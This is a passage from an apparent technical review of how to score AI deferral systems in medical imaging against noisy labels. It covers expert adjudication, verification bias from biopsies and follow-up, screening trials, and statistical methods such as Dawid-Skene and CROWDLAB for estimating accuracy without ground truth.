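At a minimum, another group of experts should choose the same corrected label. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, tested this by having two separate panels, each with three radiologists per image, label the same 1,100 chest X-rays from India. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect.

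| Finding | Two individual readers | Two majority votes | Two adjudicated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Discussion clearly helped with fractures, where most disagreements arose because a reader had overlooked the break. Once one reader pointed it out, the others generally accepted it. Counting a fracture as present whenever any of the three had reported it worked just as well (0.75) without any discussion.

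Discussion made no difference for airspace opacity, the finding that most deferral experiments use. The readers could usually see the abnormality but disagreed on whether to call it an opacity, edema or a nodule. The result may not carry over exactly to the NIH study, which used different images and a different number of rounds, but it is a reason to doubt that adjudicated opacity labels are much more dependable than majority votes. If two panels give different labels for the same X-ray, at least one is wrong, although agreement between panels does not prove that a label is correct.

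The panels also differed in how often they reported findings: after discussion, the second panel reported more cases of every finding except fractures than the first did. Members of each panel initially disagreed about one possible collapsed lung, and after resolving their disagreements, the two panels reached opposite conclusions. A deferral system's score could therefore depend on which panel the researchers recruited.

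### How review can go wrong

A confident or senior reader can dominate a discussion. Krause and colleagues' specialists met in person for some of their sessions, whereas the two chest X-ray studies hid the readers' names to reduce this risk. Anonymity doesn't remove the pressure to conform, because a lone dissenter still sees that both other readers disagree. In one of Duggan and colleagues' cases, a dissenter persuaded the others by measuring the heart's width against the chest's, but few disputes can be settled this way.

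Seeing earlier labels makes readings less independent, even when no one reader dominates. Three independent readings are three pieces of evidence, but a reader who changes a label after seeing the other two may only be repeating them. The 97% consensus on the NIH images is therefore much weaker evidence than 97% agreement among the first readings would have been. If reviewers see a model's answer, they may drift towards it in the same way, and the model's score then rises because it influenced the labels.

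Experts cannot correct every label error by discussing the same image. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* used CT scans to establish which abnormalities patients had, and notes that some of them may leave no reliable sign on an X-ray. Other evidence, such as biopsies or follow-up, might reveal these abnormalities.

Most reviews also skip the cases on which the first readers agreed, so unanimous mistakes stay in the test set and can leave much of the bias in place. In the previous section's example, a panel was wrong on 100 of 1,000 deferred cases. A specialist with a true accuracy of 95% scored 86%, and a model with a true accuracy of 85% scored 93%. Suppose the panel was split on 60 of its 100 errors and unanimous on 40, and a review corrects all 60. If the errors that the specialist and the model each share with the panel are spread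 evenly across the split and unanimous cases, the specialist's score rises to 91.4% and the model's falls to 88.2%. The specialist then leads by 3.2 points, compared with a true gap of 10.

Using the model to choose which labels to check would be worse. In the same example, the model agrees with 90 of the 100 wrong labels, so it could flag at most the other 10. Correcting those 10 would raise both scores by about one point and leave the model's false lead at 7 points. The audits of image collections used a separate classifier, but a classifier trained on similar labels will also agree with some of the wrong ones and fail to flag them. This is partly why the audits' error rates are minimum estimates.

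### Deferral scores on corrected labels

No deferral study discussed so far scores the same system against both majority votes and reviewed labels. Nguyen and colleagues used adjudicated labels for the chest X-rays but did not report a majority-vote score for comparison. The effect of label correction on the measured gain from deferral is therefore unknown, though published results give an idea of how few corrected labels it would take to change that gain.

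On airspace opacity, Mozannar and colleagues' method scores 91.3%, and the next best of the seven methods they compare scores 90.8%. Their test sets contain about 875 X-rays, so the difference is about four images. A review that changed a few labels could reverse the order.

The measured gain is more robust to label corrections. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, deferring about a fifth of these X-rays raises accuracy on the deferred images by 20.9 points. The expert matches the label on 37 more of the roughly 175 deferred images than the model does. Each time a review overturns a label that the expert matched and the model did not, this lead shrinks by two. Nineteen such reversals, or 11% of the deferred images, would eliminate the lead if no others went the opposite way. That would be a high rate for a whole test set, since discussion changed only 6% of the retinal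 grades, but it is possible for the hardest fifth of the images.

Some of the data for a direct test already exists. According to Google Cloud, five radiologists later independently labelled 810 of the adjudicated test X-rays. The majority vote of three became a second reference label, and the other two served for comparison. Both sets of labels include collapsed lung, so a researcher could let a system defer to one of the comparison radiologists and score it against both the adjudicated label and the majority vote, keeping the model, expert and images the same. However, the second set has no exact counterpart to airspace opacity, and 810 X-rays may contain too few collapsed lungs for a precise answer.

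A new review could be much smaller than a full relabelling. Reviewers need to see only the deferred cases on which the expert and the model disagree, since no others affect the measured gain. They should see all of these cases, including those on which the original panel was unanimous, or a random sample if there are too many. The scored expert should not be among the reviewers, and the reviewers should not know whether an answer came from the expert or the model.

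## Scoring deferral against biopsies, follow-up and other outcomes

When a radiologist sees a suspicious spot on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), a doctor can take a biopsy, a small sample of tissue that a pathologist examines under a microscope. Pathologists make mistakes too, as the split votes on Chaoyang show, but this pathologist has evidence that the radiologist did not have. A shadow on the mammogram can mislead the radiologist, a model and a panel of reviewers without changing what the cells look like.

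The pathologist's errors are mostly unrelated to the radiologist's and the model's, so they may shrink the measured effect of deferral but will rarely reverse it. This makes outcomes such as biopsy results the strongest alternative to a panel's opinion, provided the outcome is known in every case, but the person being scored often decides who has a biopsy.

### Biopsies, follow-up and records

Biopsy results come back within days, but the procedure is invasive, so doctors need a reason to do one. Follow-up means waiting to see whether disease appears. Doctors call a breast cancer an interval cancer if it is diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next scheduled screening, and researchers can count that mammogram as a miss. Outside medicine, the outcome is usually a recorded event, such as an unpaid loan or a new arrest.

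Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler released HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 skin photographs, in 2018 and gave the source of each label. Pathologists examined the tissue for about 53% of the images. Another 37% show moles that doctors photographed repeatedly and that did not change over three visits or a year and a half. The labels for 9% rest only on agreement among experts, and those for the remaining 0.7% rest on a microscope scan of the living skin.

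Doctors removed the lesions that worried them and monitored many of the others, so a slow-growing melanoma that looked like an ordinary mole could be labeled a mole. This hardly matters in deferral experiments on HAM10000, because their experts are simulated.

### When only flagged cases have a biopsy

In a group of 10,000 women who have a mammogram, 100 have cancer. A radiologist flags 70 of the 100, along with 300 healthy women. All the flagged women have a biopsy, nobody else does, and researchers count every woman without a positive biopsy as healthy. They therefore calculate the radiologist's sensitivity, the share of cancers found, as 70 out of 70, or 100%, when it is actually 70%.

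A model reads the same mammograms and flags 75 of the 100 cancers. The radiologist also flagged 55 of these and missed the other 20. Scored against the biopsies, the model finds 55 of 70 cancers, and its other 20 correct flags count as false alarms.

Two years of follow-up reveal some of the cancers that the radiologist missed. Suppose 12 of the 30 cause symptoms in that time, including 8 that the model had flagged.

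| Cancers that count | Number | Radiologist finds | Model finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by biopsy after the radiologist's flag | 70 | 70 (100%) | 55 (79%) |
| The same, plus those that appear within two years | 82 | 70 (85%) | 63 (77%) |
| All | 100 | 70 (70%) | 75 (75%) |

The model finds more cancers than the radiologist, but deferring every case to the radiologist appears to raise sensitivity by 21 points when it is measured against biopsies alone, and by 8.5 points when follow-up is included. Epidemiologists call this verification bias. It is an extreme case of shared error, because every cancer the radiologist misses is also missing from the reference labels.

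Specificity, the share of healthy women the reader correctly clears, barely changes. The radiologist's is 97% either way, because 30 mislabelled women make little difference among 9,900 healthy ones.

Some women with negative mammograms have cancers that a better test can find. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on a trial among women with negative mammograms whom an AI model rated as high risk. Those who had an additional MRI scan had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower.

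Longer follow-up finds more missed cancers, but it also counts some cancers as misses when the reading was not mistaken. About 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, and some of them were not yet present or not visible on the mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and, even in hindsight, saw nothing abnormal in 82 of them (69%). Follow-up can also make the opposite error, because a slow tumour may stay hidden until after it ends and the woman is then counted as healthy.

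### Replaying past decisions

Most deferral studies with outcome labels are retrospective simulations. Researchers run a model on old images for which the clinicians' decisions and the later diagnoses are on record, then work out what a deferral system would have decided.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, scored a deferral system against patient outcomes, using mammograms from the German screening programme. The system clears a woman when the model is confident that her mammogram is normal and raises an alarm when it is confident that the mammogram shows cancer. For the remaining mammograms, it uses a single radiologist's recorded decision.

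Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, built a system called CoDoC, and *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in 2023. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and sees only its confidence score z. Let AI(z) be 1 if the model would flag a case with that score and 0 if not. With a weight λ between 0 and 1 for sensitivity against specificity, the advantage of deferring at score z is in effect

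λ · p(z | disease) · [P(clinician flags | z, disease) − AI(z)] + (1 − λ) · p(z | healthy) · [AI(z) − P(clinician flags | z, healthy)].

The first part is the gain in detected disease, and the second is the gain in avoided false alarms. CoDoC defers where their sum is positive. It estimates the probabilities from past cases and smooths them, and the smoothing matters when a hospital has data on only a few dozen cancers. The formula depends on knowing who had the disease, so missing diagnoses distort both the deferral rule and its score.

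The table gives sensitivity first and specificity second, in percent. CoDoC has several settings, and the table shows one for each comparison.

| Study and data | Source of truth | Model alone | Clinicians alone | Deferral system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues, two German sites | Biopsy for cancers found at screening, clear follow-up for healthy women | 84.6 / 91.3 | 87.2 / 93.4 | 89.8 / 94.3 |
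| CoDoC, UK, one radiologist | Biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months | 64.9 / 93.9 | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.4 / 96.5 |
| CoDoC, UK, two radiologists and arbitration | The same | 64.9 / 93.9 | 67.6 / 96.1 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| CoDoC, New York, one radiologist | Positive biopsy within 120 days | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 84.5 | 96.7 / 90.9 |
| CoDoC, Dhaka, tuberculosis, one of five AI products | Sputum test for everyone | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.2 / 67.7 |

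The German test set contains 80,058 normal exams and 2,793 cancers, all found by screening. Leibig and colleagues left out interval cancers, so the two radiologists who read each mammogram together find 100% of the cancers by construction. Their figure of 87.2% for one radiologist is a share of what both found. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* puts the programme's actual detection rate for 2011 to 2016 at 69.9–71.7%. If that rate applies here, a single radiologist finds about 61–63% of all cancers.

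If two radiologists each found a cancer with probability d, independently of the other, each one's share of the cancers that at least one of them found would be 1/(2 − d). The 87.2% share gives d = 85%, and the two together would find 98% of all cancers. In fact they find about 70%, so they must miss many of the same ones, including those that were not yet visible.

This design favours the radiologist over the model, because a radiologist's flag helps to put a cancer into the test set and cancers that only the model would have caught are missing. It therefore probably overstates the benefit of deferring to a radiologist instead of letting the model decide. It more likely understates the system's lead over the radiologist, because every extra cancer the system finds is one that the other radiologist caught.

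A newer model can also do better on test sets like this without doing better on interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial model on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, the shares were 44.5% and 45.0%.

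The UK data are better in this respect. They cover a random tenth of the women screened at two centres. Of these 25,856 women, 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. The UK screens women every three years, so this period includes the next round, which can reveal tumours that everyone missed in the first. The count also includes some tumours that grew between the two rounds. With the usual two radiologists reading the cases it deferred, CoDoC did slightly better on both measures than the radiologists alone and cut the number of human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman.

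Another setting, with deferral to one radiologist, shows why these studies do not report plain accuracy. With a sensitivity of 72.6% and a specificity of 91.8%, the system found about 32 more cancers than the model alone but raised about 530 more false alarms. Doctors might accept that trade-off, even though plain accuracy would fall by almost 2 points.

In the New York data, the radiologists' sensitivity is 96.7%, compared with 62.7% for the first reader in the UK. About 30 of the 7,074 test exams showed a cancer, so 96.7% means the radiologists missed one. More than 97% of the women in this dataset had no biopsy, and any cancer that appeared after 120 days did not count. American radiologists recall more women, which also raises sensitivity, but in the study's other American dataset they found only 50% of cancers. Much of the gap between New York and the UK probably comes from the effect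 in the worked example.

A Dutch simulation does include interval cancers, and the benefit it found was less work for radiologists. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a system in which the model decided alone when its assessment was certain, as it was for 38% of exams, and two radiologists read the rest. The system detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 for standard reading, and recall rates were also about the same. The 41,469 exams had 332 cancers found at screening and only 34 interval cancers. Interval cancers were therefore 9% of the total, far below the usual 30%, so some may be missing from the data.

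### A test for every patient

The tuberculosis data are almost free of verification bias. At three screening centres in Dhaka, all 23,954 people in the analysis had a chest X-ray and an Xpert test, which checks sputum for the genes of the tuberculosis bacterium. They had the Xpert test whether or not a radiologist found the X-ray suspicious.

Dvijotham and colleagues tried CoDoC with five commercial AI products on half of these people. For three products, deferring some cases to radiologists raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points with no clear loss of sensitivity. For the two most accurate products, specificity rose by nearly 3 points, but sensitivity fell by 1.0 and 1.3 points. The researchers found no real improvement for these two, since a model can likewise gain specificity and lose sensitivity by raising its threshold, without deferring any cases.

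To check whether a better deferral rule could have helped, they then trained one on the test cases themselves and let it defer in up to ten separate ranges of the confidence score. Even with these unfair advantages, the rule did barely better than the two products alone. The radiologists were less accurate than the products, and the confidence score did not identify the cases on which the radiologists did better. Deferral could not have failed this way on a test set where the panel was unanimous and the expert sat on the panel, because the expert's answer would always have matched the label.

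Dvijotham and colleagues note that growing the bacteria from everyone's sputum would be a better reference than the Xpert test. Patients with few bacteria can test negative on Xpert, and they may also have less visible damage on the X-ray. In that case, the test, the model and the radiologist will tend to miss the same people.

### Trials in screening programmes

A simulation assumes that radiologists would have made the same decisions with the deferral system in place. They might decide differently if the system removed most of the easy cases from their work, or if they knew that the model had been unsure. Trials avoid this assumption by having radiologists work with the system.

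The largest completed trial, MASAI in Sweden, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. The AI gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, with the AI's findings as support. The AI never decided alone, so the system routed exams between one human and two. The trial cannot separate the effect of this routing from the effect of the AI's support.

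Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This rules out a 20% increase, the limit set in advance, but does not establish a decrease. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* adds that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

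Even here the reference depends on the screening. Including interval cancers, the AI group had 7.95 known cancers per 1,000 women and the standard-reading group had 6.76. Random assignment should have made the true rates about equal. Chance may explain part of the difference, but the standard group probably also had cancers that neither screening nor symptoms had yet revealed. If its true rate was also 7.95, standard reading had a sensitivity of about 63%, not 74%.

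Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and finding those would raise sensitivity without helping anyone. A real benefit is more likely, according to the position paper, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The rate of interval cancers is the better test of benefit, and it fell by only 0.21 per 1,000 while detection at screening rose by 1.4 per 1,000.

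A Spanish trial came closer to deferral in the strict sense, because the AI cleared low-risk women without any radiologist. The trial compared this approach with standard double reading among 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024, according to France's Institut national du cancer. In this paired design, each woman's exam went through both procedures, so a cancer that the AI wrongly cleared could still be found if a radiologist flagged it. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that about two thirds of exams needed no radiologist. Detected cancers rose by over 15% and recalls by around 14%, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

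Radiology Business also describes the results as consistent across the trial's two types of imaging. But the trial's abstract, which Synapse Social reproduces, reports an increase of 1.6 detected cancers per 1,000 for ordinary digital mammograms and stable rates for tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image. These detection rates do not account for cancers that both procedures missed.

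England started a trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). MASAI's main comparison is based on about 175 interval cancers. The English trial is more than six times as large as MASAI, so it could narrow the uncertainty considerably if it also counts interval cancers.

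### Decisions that hide or change the outcome

When a screening exam is read as clear, the true outcome usually stays unknown only for a while, but some decisions hide it permanently. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017.

Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and the police later rearrest 12 of them. If we treat release as a prediction of no new arrest, the judge was right about 48 of the 60, or 80%. We can't score the other 40 decisions because we don't know what those defendants would have done if released, so the judge's accuracy on all 100 could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. For the same reason, we can't score a model's decision to release any of those 40.

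New arrests are also an imperfect measure of new crimes, because many crimes lead to no arrest and some people who are arrested are innocent. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will have more recorded arrests for the same behaviour. A model trained on arrests therefore learns about policing as well as crime, and a judge who corrects for uneven policing scores worse when arrests are the labels. Madras and colleagues tested their 2018 deferral method partly on American court data that used arrests as the outcome, with simulated decision-makers.

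Decisions can also change the outcome. A doctor who correctly foresees a heart attack may prescribe drugs that prevent it, and the record then shows no heart attack. Scored against that record, the doctor's prediction counts as a false alarm, and a model's prediction of no danger counts as correct. More effective treatment makes such scoring errors more common. Biopsies of breast tissue mostly avoid this problem because they test for the disease before treatment begins.

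### How the gains compare with the benchmarks

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment on Chaoyang, where the pathologists' own votes make the label, deferring roughly three quarters of the cases raised measured accuracy by about 15 points. The gains over the model alone are mostly smaller in the outcome studies. In the German simulation, deferral raised sensitivity by 5.2 points and specificity by 3.0. In the UK, deferring about 15% of cases to one radiologist raised plain accuracy by about 2.5 points, nearly all from fewer false alarms. In Dhaka, the gain depended on the product, and two of the five had no gain.

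The exception is New York, where deferral raised sensitivity by 10 points and specificity by 21. The model there was weak, with a specificity of only 70%, and which cancers counted depended largely on the radiologists' suspicions.

The contrast should not be attributed entirely to the labels. Chaoyang has four tissue classes, while in screening more than 98% of women are healthy and a good model leaves little room for a gain in accuracy. The systems also defer very different shares of the cases. Isolating the effect of the labels would require scoring the same system on the same cases against both a panel's opinion and the outcome, and none of these studies does so.

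The UK data would allow a similar comparison, because they include both the final decision of the two radiologists, with arbitration where needed, and the later diagnoses. If that decision served as the reference label, it would be wrong for 134 of the 414 women with cancer, and double reading would appear to have a sensitivity of 100% instead of 67.6%. The label would also favour the first radiologist, because the second could see the first one's opinion. A decision to recall a woman is not a diagnosis, so this would be a harsher test of panel labels than a vote on tissue type. But Dvijotham and colleagues planned to release the model's scores, the clinicians' decisions and the true labels, which would let anyone calculate CoDoC's gain against both the radiologists' decisions and the diagnoses.

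## Estimating accuracy when the truth is not observed

Most test cases have no biopsy result, and few research groups can pay experts to review them again. Researchers often have only a record of who gave which label to which case. Several statistical methods estimate true accuracy from such records. Each relies on an assumption about how people err, and a deferral benchmark can easily violate it.

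### Accuracy from agreement rates

Suppose three annotators choose between two labels. Each is equally accurate on both labels, and they err independently given the true label. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are p₁ and p₂,

agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 therefore give agreement rates of 0.74 for the first and second annotators, 0.66 for the first and third, and 0.62 for the second and third. To work backwards, let e = 2p − 1 for each annotator, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. The formula then becomes

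2 × agreement − 1 = e₁e₂.

The three agreement rates give the products 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves e₁² = 0.64, so e₁ is 0.8 and the first annotator's accuracy is 0.9. The other two accuracies follow by division. We recovered all three without seeing a single true label. (Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would give the same agreement rates, so we also have to assume that the annotators do better than chance.)

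In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a more general method, which handles more than two labels and annotators who confuse particular pairs of them. McCluskey, Enshaei and Hasan (2021), in *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers*, set out the steps. The method starts by treating the majority vote as the truth. From this it computes how common each label is, and a table for each annotator showing how often they choose label g when the truth is j. It then uses the tables to recompute the probability of each label for each case:

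P(truth is j | votes) ∝ (share of label j) × (product of the annotators' rates for their votes when the truth is j).

The new probabilities replace the majority vote, and the two steps repeat until the results stop changing. If the first annotator in the example votes against the other two and the labels are equally common, the products are 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 for the first annotator's label and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 for the other label. The method treats this case as nearly a tie, whereas a majority vote treats it like any other two-to-one split.

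Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two diagnostic tests are enough to estimate accuracy without knowing who has the disease, if researchers apply both tests to two groups with different disease rates. Each group provides three independent frequencies, so together they provide six, which matches the number of unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two disease rates. The method assumes that the tests err independently and that each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups.

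If all three annotators instead make the same error on 10% of the cases and follow the independent pattern on the rest, their agreement rates rise to 0.766, 0.694 and 0.658. The same calculation then gives the estimates in the second column of the table.

| Annotator | Estimate from agreement | True accuracy if all three are wrong on the shared 10% | True accuracy if all three are right on the shared 10% |
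|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.4% | 81% | 91% |
| Second | 82.9% | 72% | 82% |
| Third | 74.0% | 63% | 73% |

The estimates are 9 to 11 points too high, but they fit the agreement rates perfectly, because three unknowns can always match three rates if the unknowns are free to vary. The records cannot reveal the problem because, as the last column shows, the agreement rates would be the same if the shared 10% were so easy that everybody got them right. If the two labels are equally common, the full record of votes would also be the same.

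A fourth labeller can reveal that the independence assumption is violated. Suppose a model is 85% accurate and errs independently of the annotators. We can estimate its accuracy from its agreement with any one annotator, using that annotator's estimated accuracy from the table. This gives 77%, 73% and 69% for the three annotators. The estimates would be equal if the assumption held, so the spread is a warning. A researcher who missed it would conclude that deferring to the first annotator gains at least 13 points, when it loses 4.

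The warning almost disappears if the model has learned the panel's mistakes. If a model is also wrong on the 10% of items where the annotators share an error, and is 85% accurate on the rest, the estimates of its accuracy fall between 86% and 87%, although its true accuracy is 76.5%.

On Chaoyang, the published scores of the three pathologists imply pairwise agreement of 79%, 90% and 87% if there were no three-way splits. A four-label version of the calculation, which assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the other labels, gives estimated accuracies of about 90%, 87% and 99.8%. The estimate for the third pathologist depends heavily on the assumption that the pathologists' errors are independent. Without that assumption, the votes are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 78%.

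In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, Obradović (2022) calls that assumption "generally untenable" for medical tests, citing several earlier studies. Two tests that use the same swab will both miss a virus that the swab did not pick up. Annotators who look at the same image are in a similar position.

Some models relax the assumption by giving each case its own difficulty. One, GLAD, sets the probability that an annotator is right to 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's skill and β is larger for easier cases. GLAD can describe images on which competent people can only guess, such as the unclear ones in the earlier examples. But β is always positive, so a competent annotator's chance of being right never falls below half, and GLAD cannot describe the Chinese idioms that more than 85% of workers mistranslated.

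Even when annotators err independently, Dawid and Skene's method may improve only slightly on majority voting. McCluskey and colleagues ran simulations that varied the number of annotators, their skill, the number of labels and the sample size. A version of the method did better than majority voting in only some settings, and made no major difference in many others.

### CROWDLAB

Adding a classifier brings in information that the votes lack, because similar images should usually have similar labels. Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, combine the classifier's predictions with the annotators' votes in a weighted average:

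consensus probabilities = (w_M × classifier's probabilities + Σ w_j × annotator j's probabilities) / (w_M + Σ w_j).

A vote counts as a probability P for the chosen label, with the remainder shared equally among the others. P is the average rate at which annotators match the majority. The weight of annotator j is

w_j = 1 − (1 − s_j)/(1 − b),

where s_j is how often j agrees with the other annotators and b is the score of always choosing the most common label. The classifier's weight has the same form, with its agreement with the majority vote in place of s_j, multiplied by the square root of the average number of labels per case.

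Suppose three annotators label every case with one of two equally common labels, each pair agrees on 80% of cases, and the classifier matches the majority vote on 85%. Then P is 0.9, each annotator has a weight of 0.6, and the classifier has a weight of 1.21. If two annotators choose A, the third chooses B, and the classifier gives B a probability of 0.9, the consensus probability of B is 58%. The consensus label is therefore B, even though the majority voted for A. If all three annotators choose A, A remains more probable even when the classifier is certain of B.

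So in this example a unanimous mistake can never be corrected. A mistaken split vote can be corrected, but only if the classifier has not learned the same mistake from the majority votes it was trained on. The weights don't prevent this, because they measure agreement with other annotators or with the majority. Copying the panel's errors therefore raises a classifier's weight. If the classifier gives the panel's unanimous wrong label a probability of 0.9, the consensus label has a confidence score of 0.9, far above the cut-off of 0.5 that Zhang and colleagues use to discard doubtful training cases.

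CROWDLAB did well when its developers tested it on a difficult subset of CIFAR-10H. They built the subset by starting with the 25 least accurate annotators and adding others, from worst to best, until every image had a label. With the weaker of two classifiers, the 100 majority labels that CROWDLAB rated lowest were wrong 17.8 times as often as average. When the labels were ranked by simple agreement among annotators instead, the ratio was 6.3.

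These conditions were favourable, however. The classifiers had been pretrained on ImageNet, so some of their information about cats and trucks did not come from the panel. Many images had only one label, often from a careless annotator, and a classifier can detect careless errors more easily than a misconception shared by trained pathologists.

Like Zhang and colleagues, Pitawela and colleagues train on CROWDLAB labels when clean ones are missing. They use these consensus labels both as the model's training target and to work out which mistakes each type of user makes. If a user is right and the consensus is wrong, the system learns to "correct" that user.

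### When a majority vote is the best guess

If annotators are interchangeable and err independently, more elaborate ways of combining their votes may not improve on the majority vote. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) works out when this happens for two labels. It compares the majority vote with the best possible guess from the same votes by someone who knows the annotators' error rates and how common each label is.

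In the simplest case every annotator has the same error rate ϱ, below one half, on both labels. With an odd number of annotators, the closest possible vote has a margin of one. That extra vote multiplies the odds in favour of its label by (1 − ϱ)/ϱ. The majority is the best guess if this is enough to outweigh the label's rarity, which requires

ϱ < ν < 1 − ϱ,

where ν is the share of cases with the first label.

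Screening often fails this condition. If 5% of patients have a disease and each reader errs 10% of the time, two out of three votes for disease raise the odds from 1:19 to 9:19. The patient then has a 32% chance of being ill, so the best guess is still "healthy". On deferred cases, the allowed range for each label's share can be narrow even when the labels are fairly balanced. If annotators err on 40% of deferred cases, each label must make up between 40% and 60% of those cases.

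If annotators recognize one label better than the other, the range also depends on the number of annotators. Two opposing votes no longer cancel exactly, and the imbalance grows with the number of such pairs.

Purificato and colleagues checked the theory on real data using expert labels. On a balanced collection with 20 labels for each of 500 items, majority voting and the supposed best guess were both 94.2% accurate and agreed on every item. The results for D-Product, a collection of pairs of product descriptions, are harder to interpret. According to the paper's text, the condition holds there, but the results table marks the condition as failing. The published error rates support the table, because when two of three annotators choose the rarer label, the more common label is still about three times as likely to be correct.

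Majority voting and the supposed best guess both scored 90.5% on D-Product, while Dawid and Skene's method scored 94.0%. The "best" guess can lose because it uses one average error table for all annotators, and a method that learns who is more reliable can do better. (On another balanced collection, the same method scored 50.2%, no better than a coin toss, while majority voting scored 88.7%. A fault in the software or its settings seems a likelier explanation than a weakness of the method.)

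Assuming that annotators are interchangeable is especially risky in deferral research, since a system that chooses between experts is useful only if the experts differ. Even the best guess from a set of votes can be poor. In one of the paper's simulations, the condition holds exactly, but both methods are right on only 78.5% of cases.

### One label per case

A researcher who only wants to know which of two systems is better may not need accurate labels. Random label errors only shrink the measured difference, and a larger test set can make up for that. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove that when two classifiers are compared using a fixed number of binary labels, and that number is large enough, collecting one label for each of many cases works better than collecting several for each of fewer cases.

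A rough calculation shows why. If each label is right with probability q, random errors multiply the difference by 2q − 1, as before. Taking the majority of three labels increases this multiplier by a factor of

1 + 2q(1 − q),

which is at most 1.5. Spending the same labels on three times as many cases improves the ratio of signal to noise by √3, or about 1.73. The extra cases therefore win at every q. Dorner and Hardt's proof needs more precise tools, and they also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings numerically without finding a convincing exception.

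In their theorem, the correct label is the one that most of the whole annotator population would choose, so a mistake that most annotators make does not count as a mistake. The theorem also assumes that q_b ≥ q_w, where q_b is the rate at which labels are right on cases that only the better classifier gets right, and q_w is the same rate on cases that only the worse one gets right. This prevents wrong labels from helping the worse classifier more than the better one.

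This condition can fail badly when one competitor sits on the panel. Suppose the panel has three experts who are each right 80% of the time, and we compare one of them with an outside model that is right 90% of the time, with all errors independent. The reference label for each case comes from a panel member drawn at random, so a third of the time it is the scored expert's own. When only the model is right, the reference label is right with probability ⅔ × 0.8 = 0.53. When only the scored expert is right, the reference label is right with probability ⅓ + ⅔ × 0.8 = 0.87. The model is the better competitor, so q_b is 0.53 and q_w is 0.87.

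| Reference label | Panel member's measured accuracy | Model's measured accuracy | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random label from a panel of three | 78.7% | 74.0% | −4.7 points |
| Majority of the panel of three | 84.0% | 81.7% | −2.3 points |
| One random label from a panel of five | 74.4% | 74.0% | −0.4 points |
| Majority of the panel of five | 81.4% | 85.4% | +3.9 points |
| One label from someone other than the expert | 68.0% | 74.0% | +6.0 points |

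The true lead is 10 points. The majority vote of a panel of five ranks the two correctly and single labels do not, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the theorem. Collecting more cases with single labels would only make the wrong ranking more certain. The condition holds again if the label comes from someone other than the expert, which is the simplest form of a leave-one-out reference.

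Deferral also raises the cost of each new case, because the scored expert has to answer it. Dorner and Hardt list expensive unlabelled data as an exception to their advice. If the expert's answer costs as much as a label, a case with one label costs two units and a case with three labels costs four. On the same budget, the single-label design then covers only twice as many cases, which improves the signal by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. By the same rough calculation, three labels per case are better when annotators are right less than about 71% of the time, as they may well be on deferred cases.

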